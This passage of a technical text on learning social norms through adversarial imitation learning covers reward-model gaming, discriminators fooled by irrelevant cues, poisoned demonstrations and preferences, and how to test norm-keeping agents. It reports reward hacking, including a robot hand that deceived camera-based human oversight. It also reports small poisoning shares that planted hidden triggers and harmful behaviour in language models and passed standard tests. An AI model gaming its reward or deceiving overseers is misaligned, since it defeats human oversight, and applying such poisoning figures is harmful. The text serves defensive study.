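The reward models used to train language models can be gamed in the same way. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy alone reduced the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94, so the choice of penalty mattered much less here than having one. They didn't train on the larger reward model for comparison because they found that enough optimization could game it too.

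Selection alone can game a reward model, without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the selected answer outscores an ordinary one with probability N/(N + 1), while the loss in true quality can grow with N. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed. The selected answer then wins 99% of comparisons and its score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, although it is no better than the others. Selecting more randomly limits this overestimate however large N becomes, but it also makes the win rate level off below 100%. In one setting of the formula, the win rate levels off at 76% and the overestimate at one standard deviation.

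Other recent methods lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes an answer whose internal representation is far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar answers in best-of-N selection. Its proof of an advantage over ordinary selection covers only very simple networks, in a setting it calls an abstraction and not a realistic model of language. Like the ensemble, these methods can penalize a good answer because it is unfamiliar.

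Gaming can also defeat human oversight. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The risk is likely to grow as language models take on longer tasks. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions is the same as comparing the situations they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues expect these comparisons to diverge once models use tools or act over many turns, when a series of individually ordinary actions can lead to a situation that neither the data nor the reward model covers.

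## When the discriminator or its teachers are misled

A norm model can be wrong even before a later agent exploits it. The discriminator learns whatever separates the demonstrations from the agent's runs, because its loss doesn't distinguish differences in norms from irrelevant ones. If people record their demonstrations in daylight and the agent trains in the dark, brightness alone separates the two, and the norm model may score the lighting instead of the rescues.

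### Cues that have nothing to do with the norm

Irrelevant cues gain influence as the agent improves. Early in training the agent is clumsy, so the discriminator can identify it by its behaviour. Once it behaves much like the demonstrators, most of the remaining differences are irrelevant, and a reward that depends on them no longer guides the agent. Żołna and colleagues showed this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. They used GAIL, with an added rule that ended a run early once the agent seemed to be succeeding. An agent that had to lift a red block earned about 165 of a possible 200 points. With two irrelevant blocks added to the table, it earned about 30.

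The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. The agent did much better when its training runs started from those same positions. Żołna and colleagues also recorded 25 extra demonstrations that they kept out of training. The discriminator classified these as the agent's, although it rated the training demonstrations as almost certainly human.

Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each run, which contain no evidence of skill because neither the person nor the agent has achieved anything yet. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training reverses its loss on them, so it has to unlearn the distinction. With this addition, the agent earned about 180 points in the crowded scene. It also needed random distortions of the training images, and earned about 10 points without them. General regularization is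 not enough, because a discriminator that judges lifting has to detect where blocks are.

In the warehouse, the same remedy could stop the discriminator from memorising the workers' starting positions. But the first ten steps would be a poor choice there, because Peschl's demonstrator starts rescuing people at once. Its early moves already show the norm, and the discriminator would have to unlearn that too. It would be safer to use only the starting arrangement, or runs in which both sides move at random, which worked about as well for the robot arms.

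Human recordings would add cues of timing and style. People pause to think, and in a grid world each pause appears as a "do nothing" action. A discriminator could identify people by these pauses, and the agent would then earn reward for standing still beside a lost worker. The designer can delete the pauses after deciding they are irrelevant, but slowing down near a frightened person may be part of the norm. Whether a pause matters is harder to judge than which blocks matter for lifting, because nobody has written the norm down.

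*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes relying more on the data for this judgement, by penalizing the discriminator for using cues whose connection with the label changes from one part of the data to another. The penalty would not apply to a cue that is the same in every demonstration, such as daylight, so the designer still has to record people under varied conditions.

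### Rewards that make runs too long or too short

Most programs give no reward after a run ends. If the agent can end a run, a reward that is always positive therefore encourages it to continue, and one that is always negative encourages it to stop.

| Reward per step | Sign | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), common in GAIL | never negative | the agent loops or dawdles near the goal |
| log D | never positive | the agent ends the run as soon as it can |
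| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | either, but mostly negative early in training | the agent ends the run before it has learned to imitate |

The remedy is the same for all three: give the state after the end a learned reward, or fix the length of every run.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three squares. The expert walks from the first square to the second and then to the goal. The agent walks to the second square, steps back to the first, returns to the second and then goes to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move to the second square, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0 points. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 points and the loop returns 2.44, so the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert. AIRL's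 reward gives the same moves 0, 0.69 and minus infinity, which rules out the loop.

AIRL's difficulty comes earlier in training. Once the discriminator has learned to recognize an untrained agent, it may assign D = 0.1 to a typical move, and the agent loses 2.2 points. The agent can avoid further losses by ending the run.

A bias of this kind can also make a bad reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot earned 0.69 points for every step it stayed upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that had copied demonstrations directly. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. One extra training run with D fixed at 0.5 can therefore serve as a control, showing how much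 of the performance does not depend on the demonstrations.

Their remedy adds an artificial state that the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in the demonstrations as well as in the agent's runs, and learns a reward r_end for it. The last move of a run then earns its own reward plus

γ · r_end/(1 − γ)

which is 99 times r_end for γ = 0.99. If experts finish early and the agent dawdles, the finished state becomes typical of experts and earns a positive reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing this sum directly was much less stable than letting the learning algorithm estimate it. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes two costs of the method: it turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and somebody has to modify the environment to add the extra state.

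Peschl took the simpler course and fixed every warehouse run at 75 steps, which protects the agent only while the length stays fixed. At the end of AIRL's training f equals log πE, which is never positive, so a frozen norm model penalises the agent for every step. This matters if the robot later works in a building with a door that lets it leave early. On the way to a worker, demonstrators usually have two equally good moves, so each step scores log 0.5 = −0.69 and a rescue of 24 steps scores about −17. If demonstrators left early once in 1,000 choices, walking straight out scores −6.9, so the robot does better by leaving without rescuing anyone. During AIRL, the −log π term cancels these penalties for a policy that copies the demonstrators. When an agent is trained on the frozen norm model, only the designer's bonus for varied behaviour offsets them, and if that bonus is small, most of the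 penalty remains. A designer who adds a door should therefore retrain the norm model with demonstrators who use it.

### Teachers who break the norm

A discriminator that relies only on behaviour still depends on the people who supply it. AIRL cannot distinguish a demonstrator's lapse from something the norm allows. If people step on a vase once in 1,000 recorded choices, the move scores log 0.001 = −6.9. If somebody plants 20 more recordings in which the vase breaks, the move's share rises to 2.1% and its score to −3.9. With the single loop and λ = 0.5, this has the same effect on the agent as adding 3 points of task reward to the move. Raising the score by another 2 points would take about 160 more recordings, because each planted recording raises it less than the one before.

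The planted runs' share of the whole dataset can also understate their influence. If the norm matters in only 20 of 1,000 demonstrations, ten planted runs make up 1% of the dataset but a third of the evidence about the norm.

Experiments on poisoned demonstrations and preferences have mostly used other learning methods, but they also find that a small share of poisoned data can be enough to mislead the learner. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated racing car that copies an expert's actions directly, without learning a reward. They added a small visual mark to about 2.3% of the recorded images, all paired with the same action, and left the actions unchanged. The mark then triggered that action in 96% of cases, compared with 31% for a car trained on clean data. Without the mark, the car scored 839 points on average,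 against 841 for the clean version, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the fault. They did not test AIRL, but a discriminator could learn the same false association because it also learns from whatever accompanies expert actions.

*SAFER* (2025) summarizes work from 2024 in which inserting 0.5% poisoned preference pairs was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. It also cites work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model and got past conventional defences. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) used a larger share, 4.6% of the preference pairs in one of its datasets. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that, on the PoisonBench benchmark, the effect of poisoning grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Going from 0.5% to 1% would therefore increase the effect as much as going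 from 5% to 10%. The scores in the vase example follow the same curve, because f is a logarithm.

Poisoning does not always work so well. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, and the preference the models learned from them carried over only partially to new prompts. The models' scores for ordinary helpfulness still rose, so here too a standard test did not reveal the poisoning.

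Random errors are much less harmful than planted ones because they partly cancel out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model remained competitive on two benchmarks after random labels replaced 25% of its training labels, and declined moderately at 50%. But those benchmarks measure how often the model ranks two answers correctly, and this accuracy can hide considerable damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels at random and also measured the margin, the average difference between the scores of the better and worse answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A small model's margin fell by half once 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's once 33% were.

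It also matters which comparisons are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, almost all of the signal was lost, but swapping the easiest 30% left most of it intact. Peschl spread his simulated adviser's random answers evenly over the questions. Real advisers probably err most when the options are close, so his tests may understate the harm.

People may not notice when their recorded choice is changed. Wu asked 50 participants to choose the better of two answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. An adviser's written reasons are therefore weak evidence that the program recorded the right choice. Preferences can also be recorded wrongly by accident, as happened with a scoring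 bug Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Nine of the fifteen models Wu tested almost always objected when told they had chosen the other answer. But when the experimenter correctly stated their choice and then pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

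A prejudice that all the demonstrators share is harder to find than a planted recording. Suppose everyone fetches the company's workers and walks past visitors. AIRL would learn that walking past a visitor is normal, and recording more people from the same company would only reinforce this. Detailed instructions might help, but Peschl warns that they could also bias the demonstrators' idea of the norm. It seems better to recruit demonstrators from outside the company, including some of the people the robot is supposed to help.

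A designer can defend against planted recordings by limiting how many runs one person contributes and recording who supplied each. Retraining the norm model without one person's runs shows how much that person changed it. In the warehouse, this takes another 3 million steps per person, so it is practical for ten demonstrators but not for thousands. Separate norm models for each group also help, because the designer can discard a corrupted model and keep the rest.

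### An adviser who wants broken vases

In MORAL, the adviser who compares runs also influences the agent. Peschl and colleagues tested a malicious adviser in Delivery, using the norm models of the two groups that help people and clean tiles but leaving out the task reward. The adviser answered 25 questions and always preferred the run that broke more vases. Averaged over three training runs, the agent still broke fewer vases as training continued.

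Both groups of demonstrators had avoided the vases, so both norm models penalized breaking them. The adviser's answers could only shift weight between the models, and weights can't be negative, so no answer could turn the penalty into a reward. Peschl therefore calls the result unsurprising.

He also offers a theorem that if every group's model gives a set of bad runs a low enough probability, the combined agent will rarely produce them, whatever the weights. The proof uses the weighted geometric mean of the groups' behaviour. Suppose the only options are breaking a vase and walking around it. The combined agent's odds of breaking it are then the weighted geometric mean of the groups' odds. If both groups break it 1% of the time, so does the combined agent. If one group breaks it 1% of the time and the other 50%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and equal weights give combined odds of about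 1 to 10, or 9%. If a malicious adviser raises the careless group's weight to 0.9, the combined agent breaks the vase 39% of the time.

A corrupted group of demonstrators is therefore more dangerous than a malicious adviser alone. Peschl and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if every norm model leads to safe behaviour. The protection also applies to anything else the groups share, so if both groups walk past visitors, a well-meaning adviser cannot correct the prejudice by changing the weights.

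### How far the guarantee reaches

Agreement about vases may not be enough if the groups disagree about everything else. Suppose the robot can help somebody, clean a tile or break a vase, and both groups break the vase 1% of the time. Helpers almost always help and cleaners almost always clean. With equal weights, the blend depends on how often helpers clean and cleaners help.

| Each group does the other's job | The blend breaks the vase |
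|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 5% |
| 0.1% of the time | 14% |
| 0.01% of the time | 33% |

The geometric mean favours options that no group strongly avoids. In the last row, both groups avoid the vase less strongly than one of them avoids each job, so breaking it becomes the compromise. In general,

P(bad runs) ≤ P₁(bad runs)^w₁ × … × P_k(bad runs)^w_k / overlap

where the overlap is the sum of p₁^w₁ × … × p_k^w_k over all runs. It equals 1 if the groups behave identically and shrinks as they have less in common. (Peschl's own bound counts the bad runs instead of adding up their probabilities. The version here follows from Hölder's inequality and is tighter.) How rare the bad runs have to be therefore depends on the groups, and Peschl calls the theorem an approximate justification, not a formal criterion that will hold everywhere. The agents in Delivery probably escaped this trap because they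 could nearly always walk around a vase, which neither group avoided.

Peschl states the theorem for all finite decision processes, but its proof assumes that the policy's runs match the geometric mean exactly, which chance events can prevent. Suppose the only route to a delivery crosses a wet floor, where the robot slips and breaks a vase half the time. If both groups' recordings contain only crossings without a slip, both models may give breakage a probability of 1%. The robot will still break a vase in half of its crossings, because no policy can control whether it slips. Random starting positions are less of a problem, since the proof can treat each one separately.

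The theorem assumes that the weights add up to 1, but MORAL also allows both to be close to zero. Suppose the run with more broken vases scores 0.2 points lower on both norm models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 25 answers favouring that run would multiply the odds of near-zero weights, relative to weights of 0.5 each, by about 14. If both weights came close to zero, the bonus for varied behaviour would dominate, and the robot would wander over vases by chance. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would prevent this.

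A hand-written task reward removes the guarantee. The delivery reward doesn't depend on vases, so in the geometric mean it acts like another group of demonstrators who step on any vase in their way. An adviser who wants broken vases could ask for more deliveries, and the agents in Delivery did break more vases as the weight on deliveries rose. Peschl notes that the theorem would still apply if the behaviour implied by the task reward were safe, but checking this requires training an agent on that reward first, whereas people can inspect demonstrations directly. His test with a malicious adviser left out the task reward, so that adviser could not ask for more deliveries. A designer who doesn't fully trust the adviser should fix the weight on the task in advance and use the adviser's answers only to divide the remaining weight among the norm models.

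## Testing whether the agent keeps the norm

Bad demonstrations, a misled discriminator and gaming can all produce an agent that scores well on its norm model and still breaks the norm. Testers therefore have to examine what the agent does. They should first run the tests that don't require human judges, because there is no need to recruit judges for an agent that fails those tests.

### Counting violations

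Testers first define a violation, such as a broken vase or an abandoned worker, and then count violations directly. In Delivery, Peschl and colleagues counted broken vases, which the task reward ignores. The designer could also have penalized any violation that a program can count, but a count kept out of training is a better test because the agent has had no incentive to game it.

Testers should also report how often the agent had a chance to break the norm. If a vase stands in the robot's way in one run out of ten, 100 runs contain only about ten tests of whether the robot avoids vases.

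An average can hide how violations are distributed across runs. MORAL's agent saved an average of 5.76 of the six workers in the warehouse. It could have done so by leaving one worker behind in 24% of runs, or all six in 4%. The first pattern suggests that the last rescue is not worth the detour, while the second suggests that the agent occasionally fails completely. Reporting the share of runs with at least one violation would help distinguish them.

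Task results and violation counts should come from the same runs, because a robot can avoid breaking vases by standing still, or do its job perfectly while ignoring the norm. Reporting the best task result from one norm weight λ with the lowest violation count from another would present the results of two agents as if one agent had achieved both.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent breaks a norm in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, n clean runs rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%, so the highest remaining rate is

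p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a violation, the agent may still break the norm in 3% of runs. Ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs, and more if the testers see any violations.

| Violations seen | Highest rate still possible after 100 runs | After 1,000 runs | Runs needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
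| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.63% | about 6,300 |

Testers have to fix the number of runs in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if they stop as soon as the figures look good. A large test takes little compute in simulation. For example, 3,000 warehouse runs of 75 steps each take 225,000 steps, less than a tenth of the 3 million that Peschl used to train the norm model. The same test would take 50 hours with a physical robot if each run lasted one minute.

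For the abstract, Peschl tested each agent in 100 runs and drew error bars of two standard deviations. These bars are misleading when violations are rare. An agent that saved everybody in all 100 runs would have a standard deviation of zero and no visible error bar, but it might still abandon somebody in 3% of future runs.

The same formula applies to retraining, with training runs in place of test runs. If three separate training runs produce an agent that keeps the norm, as many as 63% of training runs could still produce one that doesn't. Peschl and colleagues used three seeds for their main warehouse result and for the test with a malicious adviser. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten would take 29 successful training runs, or at least 174 million steps in the warehouse. The computation required explains why they used so few seeds, but three can show only that a method sometimes works.

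### New layouts and a new agent

Because the starting positions in the warehouse are random, test runs show whether the agent can handle new arrangements in the same building, but not whether it would still rescue people if someone added a wall or moved the extinguisher. An agent that fails in a changed building may simply be unable to find its way. To check this, testers can train a second agent on the true reward in the original building and run it in the changed one. If the second agent also leaves workers behind, the problem is probably navigation.

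The retraining test evaluates the norm model separately from the policy that trained alongside it. The designer freezes the norm model, uses it to train a new, randomly initialized agent, and counts that agent's violations. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, applied this test to rewards learned from comparisons of runs. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the researchers could score each new agent by that same reward.

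In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards at each of several training lengths and trained five new agents on each reward. Giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its own performance but made the new agents perform worse. They suggest that a well-trained agent supplies mostly good runs, so the reward is trained on too few examples of the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with. If they are right, a norm model can get worse as the policy trained alongside it improves, and a designer who checks only that policy would miss the problem. The effect did not appear in their small tabular environments, so it may not be general.

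One of these small environments has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about equally well in both cases, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

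The length of retraining also affects performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* retrained agents on its repaired rewards with new random seeds, and the agents were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. With much longer training, however, performance in the diabetes simulation deteriorated. The paper recommends training new agents for as many steps as the repair used. That is sensible for agents meant for deployment, but a tester should also train some agents for longer to find out when the reward begins to fail.

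Running the retraining test twice helps when evaluating a norm model, first with the norm model alone and then with the task reward added at the intended λ. If the new agent breaks the norm without a task reward, the norm model has not captured the norm in a form that can train another agent. If it breaks the norm only with the task reward, either λ is too low or the task has led the agent into cases the norm model doesn't cover. MORAL's warehouse results already amount to a retraining test with the task reward included.

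### Raising the price of good behaviour

An agent may keep a norm only because breaking it never brought a net gain. In Delivery, walking around a single vase takes at most two extra steps. The agent that Peschl and colleagues trained for a ratio of 1:2:3 did about 15 jobs in 50 steps, so two extra steps mean about 0.6 fewer jobs. A tester could place eight vases in a row between the robot and a cluster of packages. From the middle of the row, the detour takes eight extra steps, or about 2.4 jobs. Lengthening the row one vase at a time would show how long the detour must be before the agent starts to break vases, which is more informative than a violation rate for a single detour length.

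The robot might also break vases because the row is unfamiliar, so testers should repeat the runs with the packages on the robot's side, where crossing the row gains it nothing. If it still breaks vases, the reward for crossing is not the explanation. This test cannot show that the robot would keep the norm if breaking it earned a larger reward than any tested.

To check for irrelevant cues, testers similarly run the same starting positions twice, changing only something that should not matter, such as the lighting or an unused object, and compare the number of violations. Comparing the norm model's scores is not enough, because a large change in the scores can be harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward network on images of a small grid world in which the agent earns a point for covering a goal block. Adding a second goal block distorted the network's scores,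 but they still led to a good policy. The paper also describes a change that would make the learned reward fail completely. If the world contained an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would send the agent to that object, although doing so earns nothing under the true reward.

### Testing without a true reward

To make any of these counts, someone has to know what a violation is. In the grid worlds, Peschl and colleagues could check the agent against the reward they had written for the demonstrators. An implicit norm in the real world has no such reward, which is why the agent has to learn it.

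The text-game benchmarks Jiminy Cricket (2021) and MACHIAVELLI (2023) label harmful acts in existing games in advance, so a program can count an agent's harmful acts alongside its game score. However, this method assumes that the annotators' judgement is correct, and text games cannot show whether a robot passes too close to somebody.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of 182 real and 4,245 simulated robot runs, along with variants with different walls. Viewers rated each run from 0 to 1, taking into account the robot's stated task, because passing people at speed is more acceptable for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment than for one going to recharge.

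The 49 raters gave 6,481 scores, but only 22 raters and 4,402 scores remained after quality checks. Fifteen people had not answered all the control questions. Eight others contradicted themselves when they saw the same run again, and six disagreed too much with the group. These figures leave 20 raters, so two people probably failed both agreement checks. The standards for agreement were low, at only 0.1 with themselves and 0.2 with the group. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

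Removing people who disagree with the group makes the remaining ratings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A person who uses a walking frame may have good reason to object to a robot that everyone else finds polite, and this filter could remove their ratings. The remaining raters may also share a prejudice. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings and suggest that designers could train robots on it. Designers who did so would need a different test, because the network would then be another norm model that the robot could exploit.

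A social norm sometimes allows more than one action. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people looked at photographs with three or four possible paths and chose the one they would take while respecting social norms. Their choices often split between several paths. An agent that takes the second most popular path has not necessarily broken a norm, so testers should ask which paths are unacceptable as well as which one people prefer.

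The paper also tested a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, as a substitute judge. In most scenes, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths people favoured. This is weak evidence, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one half of the time with four options and two-thirds of the time with three.

Complaints and other sanctions are evidence from people the robot affects, but most violations may pass without comment. For example, someone may step aside for a rude robot without complaining. If people complain about one violation in 20, then 3,000 runs without a complaint are still consistent with a violation rate of about 2%, compared with 0.1% if they complained every time. People also complain about harmless things.

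Human judges also have trouble with rare violations because their false alarms can outnumber the violations they catch. Suppose an agent breaks the norm in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and judges recognize 90% of violations but wrongly object to 2% of clean runs. In 3,000 runs, they would flag about three real violations and 60 clean runs. A second panel should therefore review every flagged run. Judges are more useful for discovering what counts as a violation than for measuring how often it happens. Once they identify a recurring fault, a program may be able to count it over thousands of runs, while people keep watching a random sample for faults the program misses.

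### Robots among people

The doorway experiment in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real conduct than a grid world. A robot and a person approach a narrow door from opposite sides, and the robot should wait for the person to pass. People steered the simulated robot in 15 demonstrations covering seven combinations of starting points and goals. A network learned from these demonstrations to turn an overhead view and the recent movements of the robot and the person into a map of rewards. The robot plans a route on this map, and a conventional collision-avoidance program carries it out.

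Kathuria and colleagues tested the robot in 13 new situations at the same door, five times each. It succeeded in about 92% of runs, compared with 82% for the standard learning method they had extended. A hand-written rule that sent the robot back to its starting point after a deadlock also succeeded in about 82% of runs, but the person took about 20 seconds longer and the robot about 30 seconds longer. Collision avoidance alone led to deadlock in ten of the 13 situations.

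The gap between 92% and 82% is about seven of 65 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, a standard test would give p ≈ 0.07, so the improvement over the standard method could be due to chance. The simulated person never backed off, so the robot had to yield to get through the door. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the robot would yield if pushing ahead were faster. Nobody rated whether its behaviour seemed polite.

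Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested whether numerical measures could replace such ratings. They recorded a real wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, with three runs in each of eight scenarios, such as passing in a corridor or meeting someone at a blind turn. Seventy people rated the runs for qualities such as friendliness and smoothness, and the researchers compared these ratings with eleven measures, including path length and time spent within people's personal space. The measures captured part of what people responded to but missed important subjective factors. The researchers searched 2,047 combinations of measures for the best ones using only 24 runs, so some combinations would fit well by chance, and the chosen ones need checking on new runs.

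The raters saw animations from above, as did those in the study by Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues. Trepella and colleagues cite earlier work to defend this format, which directs attention to speed and distance. But *Point of View* (2026) found that people rate identical robot movements differently depending on the viewpoint, and that a nod of the robot's head improved its sociability ratings from every viewpoint. A robot could therefore earn better ratings without giving anyone more room, so testers should compare robots that make the same gestures.

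Testers also need to choose carefully whom to survey and what to ask. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), 80 online participants guessed how competent a robot seemed to the person following it. Their guesses may differ from that person's opinion, and a robot can seem competent without being considerate. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) collected ratings from both pedestrians and the robot's users in a blind test with ten groups, and the pedestrians and users disagreed about the robot's route. The paper suggests that the experts whose settings the system imitated had mainly considered the user. A norm about giving way exists largely for the pedestrian's benefit, so surveying only the robot's users is not enough.

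*Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot for residential buildings with 42 people who met it in person. The robot detects people from far away and reacts early. Participants significantly preferred this to the usual short-range reactions when the robot approached them head-on, but there was no clear benefit at a blind corner, where it could not see them in advance. Some would have preferred the robot to keep moving smoothly while they stepped aside. A program that counts a violation whenever someone steps aside would be wrong about these participants, though perhaps right about others. The paper calls for further tests with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who may find it harder to step aside.

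### Questions to ask about a claim that an agent has learned a norm

- How many violations did the testers count, and in how many runs could the agent have broken the norm?
- Did the same agents, at the same norm weight, also do their job?
- What violation rate do the results still allow? With no violations, it is about 3 divided by the number of runs.
- How many times did the designers train the agent from scratch?
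- Did a new agent trained on the frozen norm model keep the norm, even after longer training?
- How much could the agent have gained by breaking the norm in the most tempting test?
- Which layouts and irrelevant cues did the testers change?
- Who judged the runs, what did they see, and whose ratings did the testers discard?
- Did the judges include the people whom the norm protects?
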